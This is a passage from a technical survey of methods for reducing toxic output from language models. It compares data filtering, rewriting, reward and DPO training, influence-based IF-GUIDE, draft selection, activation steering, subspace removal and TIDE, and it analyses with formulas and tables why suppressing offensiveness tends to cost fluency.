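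A variant that needs less compute starts from a finished base model and trains it further on text that the classifier scores as clean. Gehman and colleagues tried this in 2020. The further training changes what the model tends to write, but it doesn't remove anything the model has already learned.

Instead of deleting offensive sentences, a program can rewrite them. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the two on very small models, in whose training data 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences clearly reduced the models' social bias and slightly hurt their performance. Deleting equally many harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the effect came from the toxic content and not from the smaller corpus. Rewriting with a large language model slightly improved performance but barely reduced bias, possibly because the rewriter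 brought in biases of its own. (The study measured bias, which is related to toxic output but not the same thing.)

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, combine rewriting with further training. A language model paraphrases each toxic text while a smaller model, trained on toxic text, acts as an anti-expert. Where the two models' predictions differ more, the program suppresses more tokens and suppresses them harder. It produces several drafts and keeps the best as training text. This training reduced the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, from 0.42 to 0.18 on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. Shao and colleagues present the method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they rewrote a hate speech collection and used models that had already finished pretraining. The experiment therefore supports further training on polite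 rewrites, but gives little evidence about the effect of rewriting a whole pretraining corpus.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a sufficiently capable general model can rewrite offensive text from instructions alone, without specialized training. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), models rewrite their own toxic outputs, and each output and its rewrite form a contrasting pair for training.

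### The classifier as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text, the classifier scores it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Left alone, the model would drift toward whatever text pleases the classifier most. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximizes the average of

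R(x) − β × ln[P_new(x) / P_base(x)]

where R(x) is the reward for text x and β sets the weight of the penalty. This has an exact solution:

P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) × exp(R(x) / β)

If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that x is not offensive, the last factor becomes P(not offensive | x)^(1/β). This is the guided decoding formula with a guidance strength of 1/β, applied to whole texts instead of single tokens. A perfectly trained model would need no separate classifier or forecast of how a sentence will continue when generating text, because its parameters would already contain both. Real training only approximates this. Korbak and colleagues tried this approach on their small models but left out the results because it could not match simpler training.

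Two of the methods tested use the classifier's score as a reward without having the model write anything. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each training sentence's loss by exp(R / β), where R is minus the Detoxify score. With β = 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.9 counts about a sixth as much as a harmless one. The model imitates offensive text less but never learns to avoid it, and toxicity fell only slightly while capabilities suffered. Unlikelihood training teaches the model to avoid offensive text. For tokens in offensive sentences, it replaces the usual loss, −ln(p), with −ln(1 − p), which grows with p, the probability the model gives the token. This made the model the hardest to provoke into toxic output of all those tested, but its LAMBADA accuracy was very low.

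Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. Either people or a classifier can supply the preferences.

### Tracing toxic behavior to training examples

A classifier can find training text that is offensive, but that may not be the text that makes the model offensive. Coalson and colleagues looked for the latter with influence functions, which estimate how the model's behavior would change if a training example counted slightly more. For a training text x and a toxic completion c of a prompt,

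influence = −∇ln P(c | prompt) · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

L(x) is the ordinary training loss on x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A little extra training on x would move the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(x), and multiplying this by the gradient of ln P measures how much more likely the toxic completion would become. Here the classifier picks the roughly 10,000 toxic completions.

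Deleting the most influential texts and retraining did little to reduce toxicity. Removing up to 10% of the training data reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but raised perplexity by 21%. Many of the highly influential texts were full of ordinary words such as "the", which matter for every completion, toxic or not.

IF-GUIDE therefore subtracts each text's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones. It also scores individual tokens, since a long document may contain only one toxic line. It then selects up to 2% of all training tokens, favoring documents with many influential tokens and including the tokens immediately next to each influential one. The selected tokens stay in the training data, but IF-GUIDE reverses the sign of their loss so the model learns to make them less likely.

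The results below are for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Perplexity is measured on held-out web text. RAD has no perplexity score because it gives most tokens a probability of zero.

| Treatment | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.34 | 18.7 |
| Deleting texts with banned words | 0.64 | 0.26 | 18.5 |
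| Deleting texts by Detoxify score | 0.51 | 0.20 | 18.6 |
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 19.1 |
| RAD | 0.25 | 0.02 | – |
| IF-GUIDE | 0.10 | 0.03 | 22.2 |
| IF-GUIDE and RAD together | 0.04 | 0.003 | – |

IF-GUIDE beats RAD on toxic prompts and roughly matches it on the others, with no extra computation at generation time. But it raised perplexity by 19%, and by 29% in a Llama model of the same size. Coalson and colleagues blame the small amount of training data. The penalty itself may also contribute, because it has no lower bound. Cutting a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand. The unlikelihood loss, by contrast, is already close to zero at a probability of one in a thousand.

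Applying the same penalty to already trained models seems to offer a better trade-off. It cut the toxicity probability by a factor of 4 to 8, compared with 7 to 10 in training from scratch, and raised perplexity by no more than 0.5%. This seems to conflict with Korbak and colleagues' finding that a late start works much worse. But the techniques differ, and a penalty on particular tokens may be easier to learn late than the meaning of a new marker.

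On one high-end graphics processor, scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours with the Llama model and 7.5 hours with a much smaller model and some shortcuts. The small model's selections worked about as well, and developers can reuse them for other models.

### Choosing among finished drafts

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and has it write several complete drafts, scores each one with the classifier, and returns the one with the lowest score. The 2021 study's version generates up to K drafts, stopping early if one scores below 0.01. The researchers selected drafts with their own classifier and measured the results with Perspective, so that the same classifier didn't both choose and grade the text.

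Scoring finished drafts has advantages over guided decoding. The classifier reads whole texts, as it did in training, so there is no need to predict how a sentence will end. The classifier can be a web service such as Perspective, because each draft needs only one request. The base model writes each draft as it normally would, so no word is forced into a place where it doesn't fit.

The drawback is that selection works least well on the prompts where most drafts are offensive, because the program can choose only from what the model has written. If 2.5% of the drafts for a prompt are offensive, the chance that four independent drafts are all offensive is 0.025⁴, or less than one in two million. If 90% are offensive, the chance is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and getting it below 1% takes 44 drafts.

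Unlike DExperts, selection among finished drafts also has a strict limit on how much it can change the model's behavior. A text that the base model writes with probability p appears among K drafts with probability at most K × p, so selection can't make any text more than K times as likely.

Rewriting gets around this limit. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a system for 15 languages that marks the words found on a list of toxic terms, has a language model rewrite the text, and checks the result with a classifier. If the text is still toxic, it goes through another round. The risk is that a rewrite becomes polite by changing the subject. Shao and colleagues guard against this when they choose among their rewritten training texts, by ranking drafts on

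λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

With λ = 0.5, a draft with a toxicity of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.90. A less toxic draft, with a toxicity of 0.02 but a similarity of 0.60, scores 0.79 and ranks lower.

### Adding a direction to the hidden states

Offensive and harmless text produce different hidden states, and the difference is somewhat consistent across texts. Activation steering relies on this consistency. The most common version, inference-time intervention, works on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head outputs a list of numbers.

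1. Run the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and record the output of every head.
2. Choose the heads that matter most for toxicity.
3. For each chosen head, subtract its average output on toxic sentences from its average output on non-toxic ones. This gives a direction v.
4. During generation, add α × σ × v to the head's output, where α is the steering strength and σ measures how much the output normally varies.

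Each token requires a few extra additions, whereas PPLM needs several passes through the model. An offensiveness classifier is useful for labeling sentences in step 1, but it isn't used during generation.

Step 2 normally uses a small classifier for each head, called a probe, to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text using only that head's output, and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. However, a head may respond to a topic that is common in toxic sentences without helping to produce them. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead rank heads by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency, the chance that a text would be toxic with a given feature and harmless without it. Nobody can observe the same text both ways, so they compute a lower bound from a linear model, after estimating shared influences such as topic with a second neural network. They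 don't claim to have proved causation.

On sentences derived from ToxiGen, the average Detoxify score of LLaMA-3-8B's output was 0.250 without steering, 0.208 when steering heads chosen by probe accuracy, and 0.183 with CausalDetox. Perplexity was 13.0, 19.4 and 13.0, respectively. On a collection of human-written pairs, the choice of heads mattered less, with Detoxify scores of 0.475, 0.379 and 0.364.

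Steering too strongly makes the text much less fluent. With 18 attention heads steered in Mistral-7B, raising the steering strength α from 2 to 5 lowered toxicity from 0.29 to 0.05, but it also raised perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8 and lowered another language model's fluency rating from 1.79 to 0.30. With only five heads, the same increase in α did little harm.

Two people also rated 60 of LLaMA's outputs without knowing which method had produced them. The average toxicity rating, where 1 means toxic and 0 non-toxic, was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with probe-based heads and 0.184 with CausalDetox. This is weak evidence because, even if there were 60 outputs for each method, the drop from 0.240 to 0.184 amounts to three or four outputs, and the difference between probe-based heads and CausalDetox to about one.

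### Removing a subspace

Another approach removes directions from the hidden states instead of adding them. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows why removing one direction at a time isn't enough. A transformer's feed-forward blocks each output a weighted sum of fixed vectors, some of which promote swear words. Deleting the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the average toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model, because the remaining vectors can combine to replace them. For example, a model without (1, 0) can still produce it as (1, 1) − (0, 1). A vector that normally suppresses swearing also promotes it when its weight is negative.

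The remedy is to remove a whole subspace, meaning every combination of several directions. If v_1 to v_k are perpendicular directions of length 1, the part of a hidden state h that lies in their subspace is

Ph = (v_1 · h) v_1 + … + (v_k · h) v_k

and the program subtracts it. GLOSS, the method that Duan and colleagues propose, collects candidate directions from every layer by comparing toxic and non-toxic sentences. It keeps those that promote many words from a list of banned terms and combines them into one subspace for the whole model. Then it removes that subspace from the feed-forward weights themselves, once and for all. Generation takes no longer than before.

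Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, use a classifier more directly. They have the model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and score each continuation as a whole. Then they mask one token at a time, and if the score drops enough, they count the token as toxic. For each toxic token they compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final hidden state, and the main directions among these gradients form the subspace. During generation the hidden state becomes

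h − β × Ph

with β between 0 and 1. If h = (3, 4), the subspace is the first axis and β = 0.5, the result is (1.5, 4). This lowered the toxicity of Mistral-7B by 38%. A hidden state with nothing in the subspace stays exactly as it was, whereas adding a direction shifts every text, however polite.

The model turns its final hidden state into logits with a single matrix multiplication, so this method amounts to adding a number to each logit, much like guided decoding. The gradient for a toxic token points toward that token's row in the matrix. Roughly, the method lowers the logits of words similar to the toxic ones in its sample, and lowers them more when the model was likely to produce one. It can't detect whether the sentence as a whole is offensive.

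### Does toxic training data make steering easier?

Steering along a direction works only if the model has a reasonably distinct direction for toxicity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions for some concepts must overlap. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a concept that is rare in the training data overlaps more with others, so steering along its direction disturbs unrelated abilities. In a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the data grew. By this reasoning, filtering toxic text out of the training data makes toxicity harder to remove later.

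Li and colleagues tested this on one-billion-parameter models. They kept about 20 billion tokens of C4 constant and varied the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the data. Then they steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. Results were best when 4chan made up 10% of the data. Toxicity scores here run from 0 to 100, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text (lower is better).

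| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

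At each steering strength, the model trained on 4chan data is less toxic on both tests, but its loss is also higher. Comparing the models at equal loss is fairer, and its advantage then depends on the test. On ToxiGen the advantage is large throughout. On RealToxicityPrompts it is modest with weak steering (a toxicity of 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, against 20.4 at 2.72 for the other model) and gone by the next step (14.3 at 2.85, against 13.3 at 2.88). The tests may differ because Li and colleagues also trained their probes on ToxiGen.

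The effect extends beyond steering. With DPO, the RealToxicityPrompts score was 29.7 for the C4 model and 13.0 for the model trained on 10% 4chan data, at nearly the same loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions gained only about two points. Li and colleagues also tried two methods similar to control tokens, which put a toxicity score or a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" next to each training text. These roughly halved the C4 model's ToxiGen score but left its RealToxicityPrompts score almost unchanged, at 28 to 30.

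These results come from small models and one very toxic data source, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share of toxic data by experiment. Adding that data also makes the unsteered model worse, which matters if others can download the model and use it without steering.

No direct reply seems to have appeared, but Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Their method, SLUNG, keeps toxic tokens in the training text but doesn't reward the model for predicting them. One version sets the loss on these tokens to zero, and the other uses the unlikelihood loss. The model still has to predict the harmless words that follow an insult, so it has to make sense of the insult without being trained to write it. They replaced about 5% of the last four billion training tokens of a one-billion-parameter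 model with Reddit threads containing toxic text. Both versions recognized toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same threads, and their output was much less toxic. Training on only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit didn't improve recognition.

Li and colleagues want the model to learn toxicity thoroughly so that someone can subtract it, while SLUNG and IF-GUIDE are meant to keep the model from learning to produce it. Nobody has compared these approaches directly. All of them, like conditional training, keep toxic text in the training data. The evidence on filtering it out is mixed. Filtering reduced toxicity less than conditional training in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, and less than IF-GUIDE in Coalson and colleagues' experiments. In the SLUNG experiments, however, the model trained only on filtered text produced the least toxic output, though it was also the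 worst at recognizing toxic comments.

### TIDE: searching for a better prompt embedding

Steering hidden states requires access to the network's internal layers, and training requires even more access. TIDE, the method of Saglam and Kalogerias, requires access only to the network's input. A language model first converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1-8B). TIDE changes these numbers slightly until the model's continuation scores as acceptable.

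The difficulty is knowing which way to change them, since a service like Perspective returns a score and no gradient. TIDE estimates the gradient by trial:

1. Generate a continuation from the current embeddings X and get its toxicity score, Φ(X).
2. Add random noise μU to the embeddings, generate again and get the new score. Do this N times with different noise.
3. Average [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)] / μ × U over the N trials. This estimates the direction in which toxicity rises.
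4. Take a step of fixed length the other way, and pull the embeddings back if they have moved too far from the original prompt.
5. Stop as soon as the continuation scores below 0.5, otherwise repeat.

Suppose a prompt's embedding is a single number, its current toxicity score is 0.80 and μ is 0.1. Noise of U = 1 gives a score of 0.70, which contributes (0.70 − 0.80) / 0.1 × 1 = −1. Noise of U = −0.5 gives 0.85 and contributes −0.25. The average is −0.625, so toxicity falls as the number rises, and TIDE increases the number.

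The changes are so small that each altered embedding is still closest to its original token, so the prompt's text is unchanged. The search took at most about three rounds on average. With N = 16, the value for Llama 3.1-8B, three rounds require 51 continuations and 51 classifier queries per prompt. Running each round as a batch keeps the total time under about 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

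Saglam and Kalogerias don't compare TIDE with using the same 51 queries to draw 51 drafts and keep the best. That simpler method would probably have done badly in their main experiments, which used a temperature of 0.1. A model writes nearly the same text every time at that temperature, so there would have been little to choose from, whereas TIDE gets its variety from noise in the prompt. The simpler method might be competitive at a temperature of 1, where drafts differ much more and TIDE needs additional continuations to average out the randomness.

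TIDE needs no training or labeled data, but it only works with models that accept embeddings as input, and commercial chat services generally accept only text.

### What each route needs

| Route | What it needs | When the cost is paid |
|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | A score for each training sentence and control over training | Once, mostly during pretraining |
| Filtering | A score for each training document and control over training | Once, before pretraining |
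| Further training on clean or rewritten text | The model's parameters and suitable text | Once, after pretraining |
| Classifier reward | The model's parameters and a score for each text | Once, during training |
| IF-GUIDE | Gradients, the training data and about 10,000 toxic completions | Once, before and during training |
| Choosing among drafts | Only the model's output and a classifier | With every reply, up to K times over |
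| Adding a direction | Hidden states and labeled sentences | Mostly once, plus a little for every token |
| Removing a subspace | Weights or hidden states, and labeled text | Once for weights; a little for every token for hidden states |
| TIDE | Prompt embeddings and a classifier | With every prompt, often dozens of continuations |

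## Why does suppressing offense tend to cost fluency?

A base model's probabilities reflect which words people usually write next. Steering shifts probability from some of these words to less usual ones. The first reduction in offensiveness lowers fluency by almost nothing, but each further reduction lowers it more than the last, and at high steering strengths the text stops reading naturally.

### The cost in a three-word example

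KL divergence measures how far steering has moved the model:

KL = sum over tokens of [new probability × ln(new probability / base probability)]

The ratio is how many times more likely steering has made a token. The formula averages the logarithm of that ratio over the tokens the steered model samples, giving a value in nats. KL is 0 if steering changes nothing, and 0.69 nats (ln 2) if every token the steered model samples has become twice as likely.

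In the waiter example, "stupid", "slow" and "kind" have offensiveness scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Without steering, the expected offensiveness of the next word is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53. At strength 1 the probabilities become 0.106, 0.511 and 0.383, and the expected offensiveness falls to 0.24. The KL divergence is then

0.106 × ln(0.106 / 0.5) + 0.511 × ln(0.511 / 0.3) + 0.383 × ln(0.383 / 0.2) = 0.36 nats

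| Strength | Expected offensiveness | KL (nats) | Reduction per extra nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.07 |

Returns diminish because steering removes the most offensive word first. By strength 3, "stupid" is nearly gone, and stronger steering can only replace "slow" with "kind", which is hardly less offensive. The average offensiveness score can't fall below 0.1, the score of the mildest word.

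The same thing happens whenever the new probability is proportional to the base probability times score^w. At strength w, raising the average of ln(score) by a tiny amount increases the KL divergence from the base distribution by w times that amount. The first improvement therefore adds almost no KL, and the same small improvement adds ten times as much at strength 30 as at strength 3.

A high KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean worse text, since "The waiter was kind" is as good a sentence as "The waiter was stupid". *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the divergence as a proxy for lost capability, which is reasonable because a model that has moved far from the original has probably changed in more than its offensiveness. The same paper shows that choosing the best of K finished drafts gives a divergence of at most ln K − (K − 1)/K. That is 0.64 nats for four drafts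 and 1.2 for eight, however long the text. In guided decoding the divergence adds up from token to token, so twenty tokens steered as hard as the waiter sentence at strength 1 would add about 7 nats. Most tokens add far less, because usually no offensive word is likely to come next.

### Where the damage comes from

Some prompts leave few inoffensive ways to continue. If acceptable tokens hold a share A of the base model's probability, banning all the others produces a KL divergence from the base model of exactly −ln A nats. The divergence is 0.05 nats when A is 95% and 4.6 nats when A is 1%. After "Shut up, you stupid", nearly every natural next word is an insult, so any inoffensive replacement will sound odd. Saglam and Kalogerias ran RAD on Llama 3.1-8B with especially provocative prompts and with sentence openings from Wikipedia. At strength 500, perplexity rose more than eightfold on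 the provocative prompts and threefold on the Wikipedia openings.

The classifier also makes mistakes, especially early in a text, when it has little to base a score on. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested safety classifiers on chatbot responses cut off at different points. Their F1 score (which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are right) was 0.53 to 0.54 with only the user's prompt and 0.65 to 0.70 with the full response. By another measure of accuracy, they reached 85 to 95% of their full performance with the first 30% of a response. The early figures may be too low, because the classifiers had trained on full responses and used a threshold chosen for full responses. But guided decoding requires scoring the opening words too, and a wrong score at the second word can make the whole sentence unnatural.

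Tokens can be pieces of words, which makes the problem worse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* notes that a sample cut off mid-word can end in "ass" and falsely trigger a classifier. The researchers were scoring finished samples, but a guided decoder constantly scores fragments. If the model's vocabulary splits "assessment" after the third letter, the decoder may penalize this harmless word before the word is complete.

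Even a classifier that sees the whole text learns to detect more than offensiveness. Kim and Cho (2023), in *GTA*, attribute this to training data that labels whole comments without showing which words made them toxic. Steering therefore lowers the probability of anything toxic comments have in common, including gloomy words such as "bad", and raises the probability of cheerful words such as "good". Kim and Cho had a small GPT-2 write texts expressing a given emotion and used a separate classifier to judge whether it succeeded. For anger, it succeeded 59% of the time without steering, 46% with DExperts, 44% with GeDi and 31% with PPLM.

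Strong guidance can also promote words that make no sense. Suppose 50 sensible tokens share 99% of the probability and each has a non-offensive score of 0.5. Thousands of irrelevant tokens share the other 1% and each score 0.99, because a random noun is unlikely to be offensive. At strength 1 the program draws an irrelevant token 2% of the time, and at strength 10 it does so 90% of the time. DExperts and RAD avoid this by excluding unlikely tokens. *DisCup* (2022) compares several methods on GPT-2 and may include an extreme case of the problem. FUDGE had the lowest average toxicity, 0.062, but a perplexity of 355, while GeDi had a toxicity of 0.091 and a perplexity of 57. FUDGE's perplexity is so far from all the others that the settings may be partly responsible.

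Methods that alter hidden states or embeddings can lose fluency for a different reason. Each layer of the model was trained only on the numbers that real text produces. This is why Saglam and Kalogerias limit how far TIDE's altered embeddings can turn away from the originals. A looser limit made the text less toxic but also less fluent. Repetition is a common failure in activation steering. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered models toward topics such as carrots, and one model repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot."

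### How strong is too strong?

*Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of fluency at eight guidance strengths. Its method tries to match each user's tolerance for offensive language, inferred from their ratings of chatbot replies. At each step, the program takes Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's top candidates for the next token and scores them with Detoxify in six categories, such as insults and threats. It weights the scores by the user's sensitivity to each category, multiplies their total by the guidance strength, and subtracts the result from the candidate's logit. It then picks the candidate with the highest adjusted logit. In the table, improvement is how much steering narrows the gap between the toxicity scores of the model's reply and those of the reply the user liked best.

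| Strength | Improvement | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.3% | 2.38 |
| 2,500 | 25.3% | 2.38 |
| 5,000 | 27.8% | 2.45 |
| 7,500 | 28.2% | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 33.6% | 2.62 |
| 15,000 | 26.8% | 7.49 |
| 20,000 | 31.4% | 7.69 |
| 30,000 | 30.9% | 11.65 |

Up to a strength of 10,000, perplexity stays between 2.4 and 2.9. At 30,000 it reaches 11.7, without a better match to the target. The strengths look large because the weighted scores are tiny. If two candidates' weighted scores differ by 0.0001, a strength of 10,000 changes the gap between their logits by 1.

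The sudden jump probably happens because the program always picks the top candidate. A penalty then has no effect until it is large enough to put another candidate first. Once the penalties outweigh most of the gaps between the base model's logits, the program picks whichever candidate has the lowest offensiveness score, whether or not it fits the sentence.

The improvement figures are noisy. They come from one run on 200 prompts, and in the final evaluation the result at strength 10,000 had a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points over three runs. The table is therefore weak evidence that 10,000 is better than 20,000, but good evidence that higher strengths bring no large gain. In the same study, expert and anti-expert steering harmed fluency less. Its perplexity rose only from 2.69 to 2.87 as strength increased from 0.25 to 2.2, though at strengths of 1 or less the replies matched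 users' preferences worse than unsteered replies did.

With RAD, the cost rises more smoothly. Saglam and Kalogerias drew three continuations per prompt from Llama 3.1-8B, at a temperature of 0.1.

| RAD strength | Toxicity probability, provocative prompts | Perplexity, provocative prompts | Perplexity, Wikipedia openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.617 | 3.54 | 3.79 |
| 10 | 0.404 | 3.65 | 3.78 |
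| 50 | 0.141 | 4.47 | 3.98 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 6.07 | 4.44 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 17.03 | 7.91 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 30.02 | 11.93 |

On the provocative prompts, the first step lowers the toxicity probability by 21 percentage points and raises perplexity by 3%. The last step lowers it by about one point and raises perplexity by 76%. On the Wikipedia openings, the toxicity probability starts at 0.003 and rounds to zero at strength 10, so steering further reduces fluency with no measurable drop in toxicity.

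### Why a small average loss can hide bad output

We can also look for damage by measuring the steered model's loss on ordinary human text, which is the average negative log-probability per token, or the logarithm of perplexity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* proves that a filter on finished drafts can barely raise this loss, no matter how biased the filter is.

Take a filter that has the model write a complete text x, accepts it with probability c(x), and otherwise has the model start again. Suppose that every text, however offensive, keeps at least a small chance e of acceptance. The filtered model then writes x with probability

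P_new(x) = P(x) × c(x) / Z

where Z is the average chance of acceptance over everything the model writes. Since c(x) is at least e and Z can't exceed 1, P_new(x) is at least e × P(x). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

new loss ≤ old loss + (−ln e) / n

For a 500-token text and an e of one in 100 million, the last term is 18.4 / 500, or about 0.04. The unfiltered model in the study had a loss of about 2.4. If a classifier flagged every text mentioning an actress, the filtered model would almost never write about one, but its loss on articles about actresses would rise by less than 2%. The rise is small because the filter reduces a document's probability only once, and the loss averages that reduction over hundreds of tokens.

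Word-by-word steering has a much weaker guarantee. If every candidate keeps at least a fraction e of its probability at each step, then by the same argument the loss can rise by up to −ln e per token, which is n times as much.

Average loss can also hide which texts a model has become worse at predicting. When the researchers trained a model on only the cleanest 22% of their web data, its loss was 2.66, compared with 2.37 without filtering. That is about the loss of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Loss rose by 0.17 on the documents that Perspective rated least toxic and by 0.90 on toxic ones. The filtering was partly meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but accuracy on LAMBADA also fell from 50% to 35%. Human raters still found the model's own writing as grammatical as they did without filtering.

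### Does perplexity measure fluency?

Perplexity depends heavily on which model does the scoring. Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same unsteered texts twice, first with a larger model from the same family as the one that generated them, then with Qwen3-14B for all of them. The switch raised perplexity by 23% for GPT-2, 26% for Llama and 58% for Gemma, and lowered it by 4% for a smaller Qwen model. Llama 3.1-8B had a lower perplexity than Qwen3-4B under the first method (3.54 versus 4.28) but a higher one under the second (4.46 versus 4.09). Saglam and Kalogerias prefer scoring within the family, because a shared scorer favors text from models in its own family. But then models from different families have different scorers, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Either method works for comparing one model before and after steering, as long as the scorer stays the same.

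Sampling settings also affect perplexity. On the provocative prompts, unsteered GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 4.13 at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.66 at a temperature of 1. At the higher temperature, RAD at strength 50 even lowered Qwen3-4B's perplexity, from 7.59 to 6.47, while hardly changing its toxicity, probably because RAD samples only from the few dozen most likely tokens.

Repetition is a more serious problem because it ruins the text while lowering its perplexity. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 20, and the model writes it ten times in a row. After the first copy, each token is easy to predict, say with probability 0.99. The perplexity of the whole text is then about 1.4, which would normally indicate very fluent text.

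Macocco and colleagues had a large language model rate the fluency of texts from 48 combinations of model and steering method, and found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and rated fluency. Texts with low perplexity were sometimes fluent and sometimes endlessly repetitive, while some with high perplexity were inventive, such as a description of rustling fabric as "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". The model's ratings seem fairly reliable. The researchers rated about 1,200 texts without knowing where they came from, and their fluency scores matched the model's in 85% of cases.

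A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, did better. This is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and it had a correlation of 0.81 with rated fluency. It worked because the main failure was repetition, but a random list of different words would get a perfect score. The correlations come from experiments that added topics to a text, so they may not fully apply to removing toxicity.

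*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines both kinds of measure:

score = (share of distinct word pairs)² / ln(perplexity)

If each token is a word and no pair repeats, the single sentence above scores 1² / ln 20 = 0.33. The tenfold copy has only 10 distinct pairs out of 99, so it scores about 0.03 despite its low perplexity. In the CausalDetox study, Wang and colleagues still used perplexity but also had GPT-4o mini rate each text from 0 (gibberish) to 2 (fluent and coherent).

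### Steering only when offense is likely

Most text needs no steering, so one way to protect fluency is to steer only when necessary. In Kim and Cho's method, gated toxicity avoidance, the base model proposes a token, and a small classifier called the gate scores the text with that token added. If the score is at or below a threshold θ, the token stays. Otherwise, an ordinary steering method chooses the token. This amounts to setting the guidance strength in the formula from Bayes' rule to 1 when the gate's score exceeds θ and to 0 otherwise.

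Kim and Cho tested the gate with three steering methods on a small GPT-2 that generated reviews, emotional messages and news on 13 topics. They used Perspective to score toxicity and other classifiers to score grammar (out of 100) and check whether the text was on topic.

| Method | On topic | Toxic texts | Grammar | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.7% | 1.85% | 84.6 | 7.9 |
| PPLM | 65.9% | 0.58% | 43.9 | 30.0 |
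| PPLM with gate | 72.7% | 0.62% | 85.3 | 8.7 |
| GeDi | 68.2% | 0.03% | 85.0 | 7.9 |
| GeDi with gate | 71.1% | 0.03% | 84.2 | 7.9 |
| DExperts | 62.9% | 0.05% | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| DExperts with gate | 71.0% | 0.05% | 84.3 | 7.9 |

The gate keeps nearly all of the reduction in toxicity and removes nearly all of the damage. Without the gate, GeDi did little damage except on certain topics. The gate raised GeDi's success rate for anger from 44% to 60%. Ten human raters saw a similar pattern in texts from a larger GPT-2. They rated 76% of texts as on topic without steering, 66% with GeDi and 76% with gated GeDi. The gate also saves time, because the slow steering models run only when needed. Writing 100 texts took 99 seconds without steering, 960 with DExperts and 210 with gated DExperts.

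With the gate's threshold θ at 0.5, 0.36% of the texts from gated GeDi were still toxic, and Kim and Cho had to lower θ to 0.005 to match ordinary GeDi's toxicity. Lowering it barely worsened grammar or perplexity, since the gate's classifier gives most harmless text a score very close to zero.

TIDE applies the same principle to whole continuations by stopping as soon as one scores below 0.5. On the Wikipedia openings, its perplexity was 3.77, practically the same as without steering. Diaconescu and colleagues instead limit activation steering to the first 20% of each reply, on the grounds that the opening largely determines how toxic the rest will be.

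Kim and Cho's test was easy for a gate because fewer than one in fifty unsteered texts were toxic. On prompts that invite abuse, the gate would trigger much more often, and fluency would fall again. TIDE's perplexity on the provocative prompts was 5.21, compared with 3.54 without steering.

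## How accurately can offensiveness be turned down?

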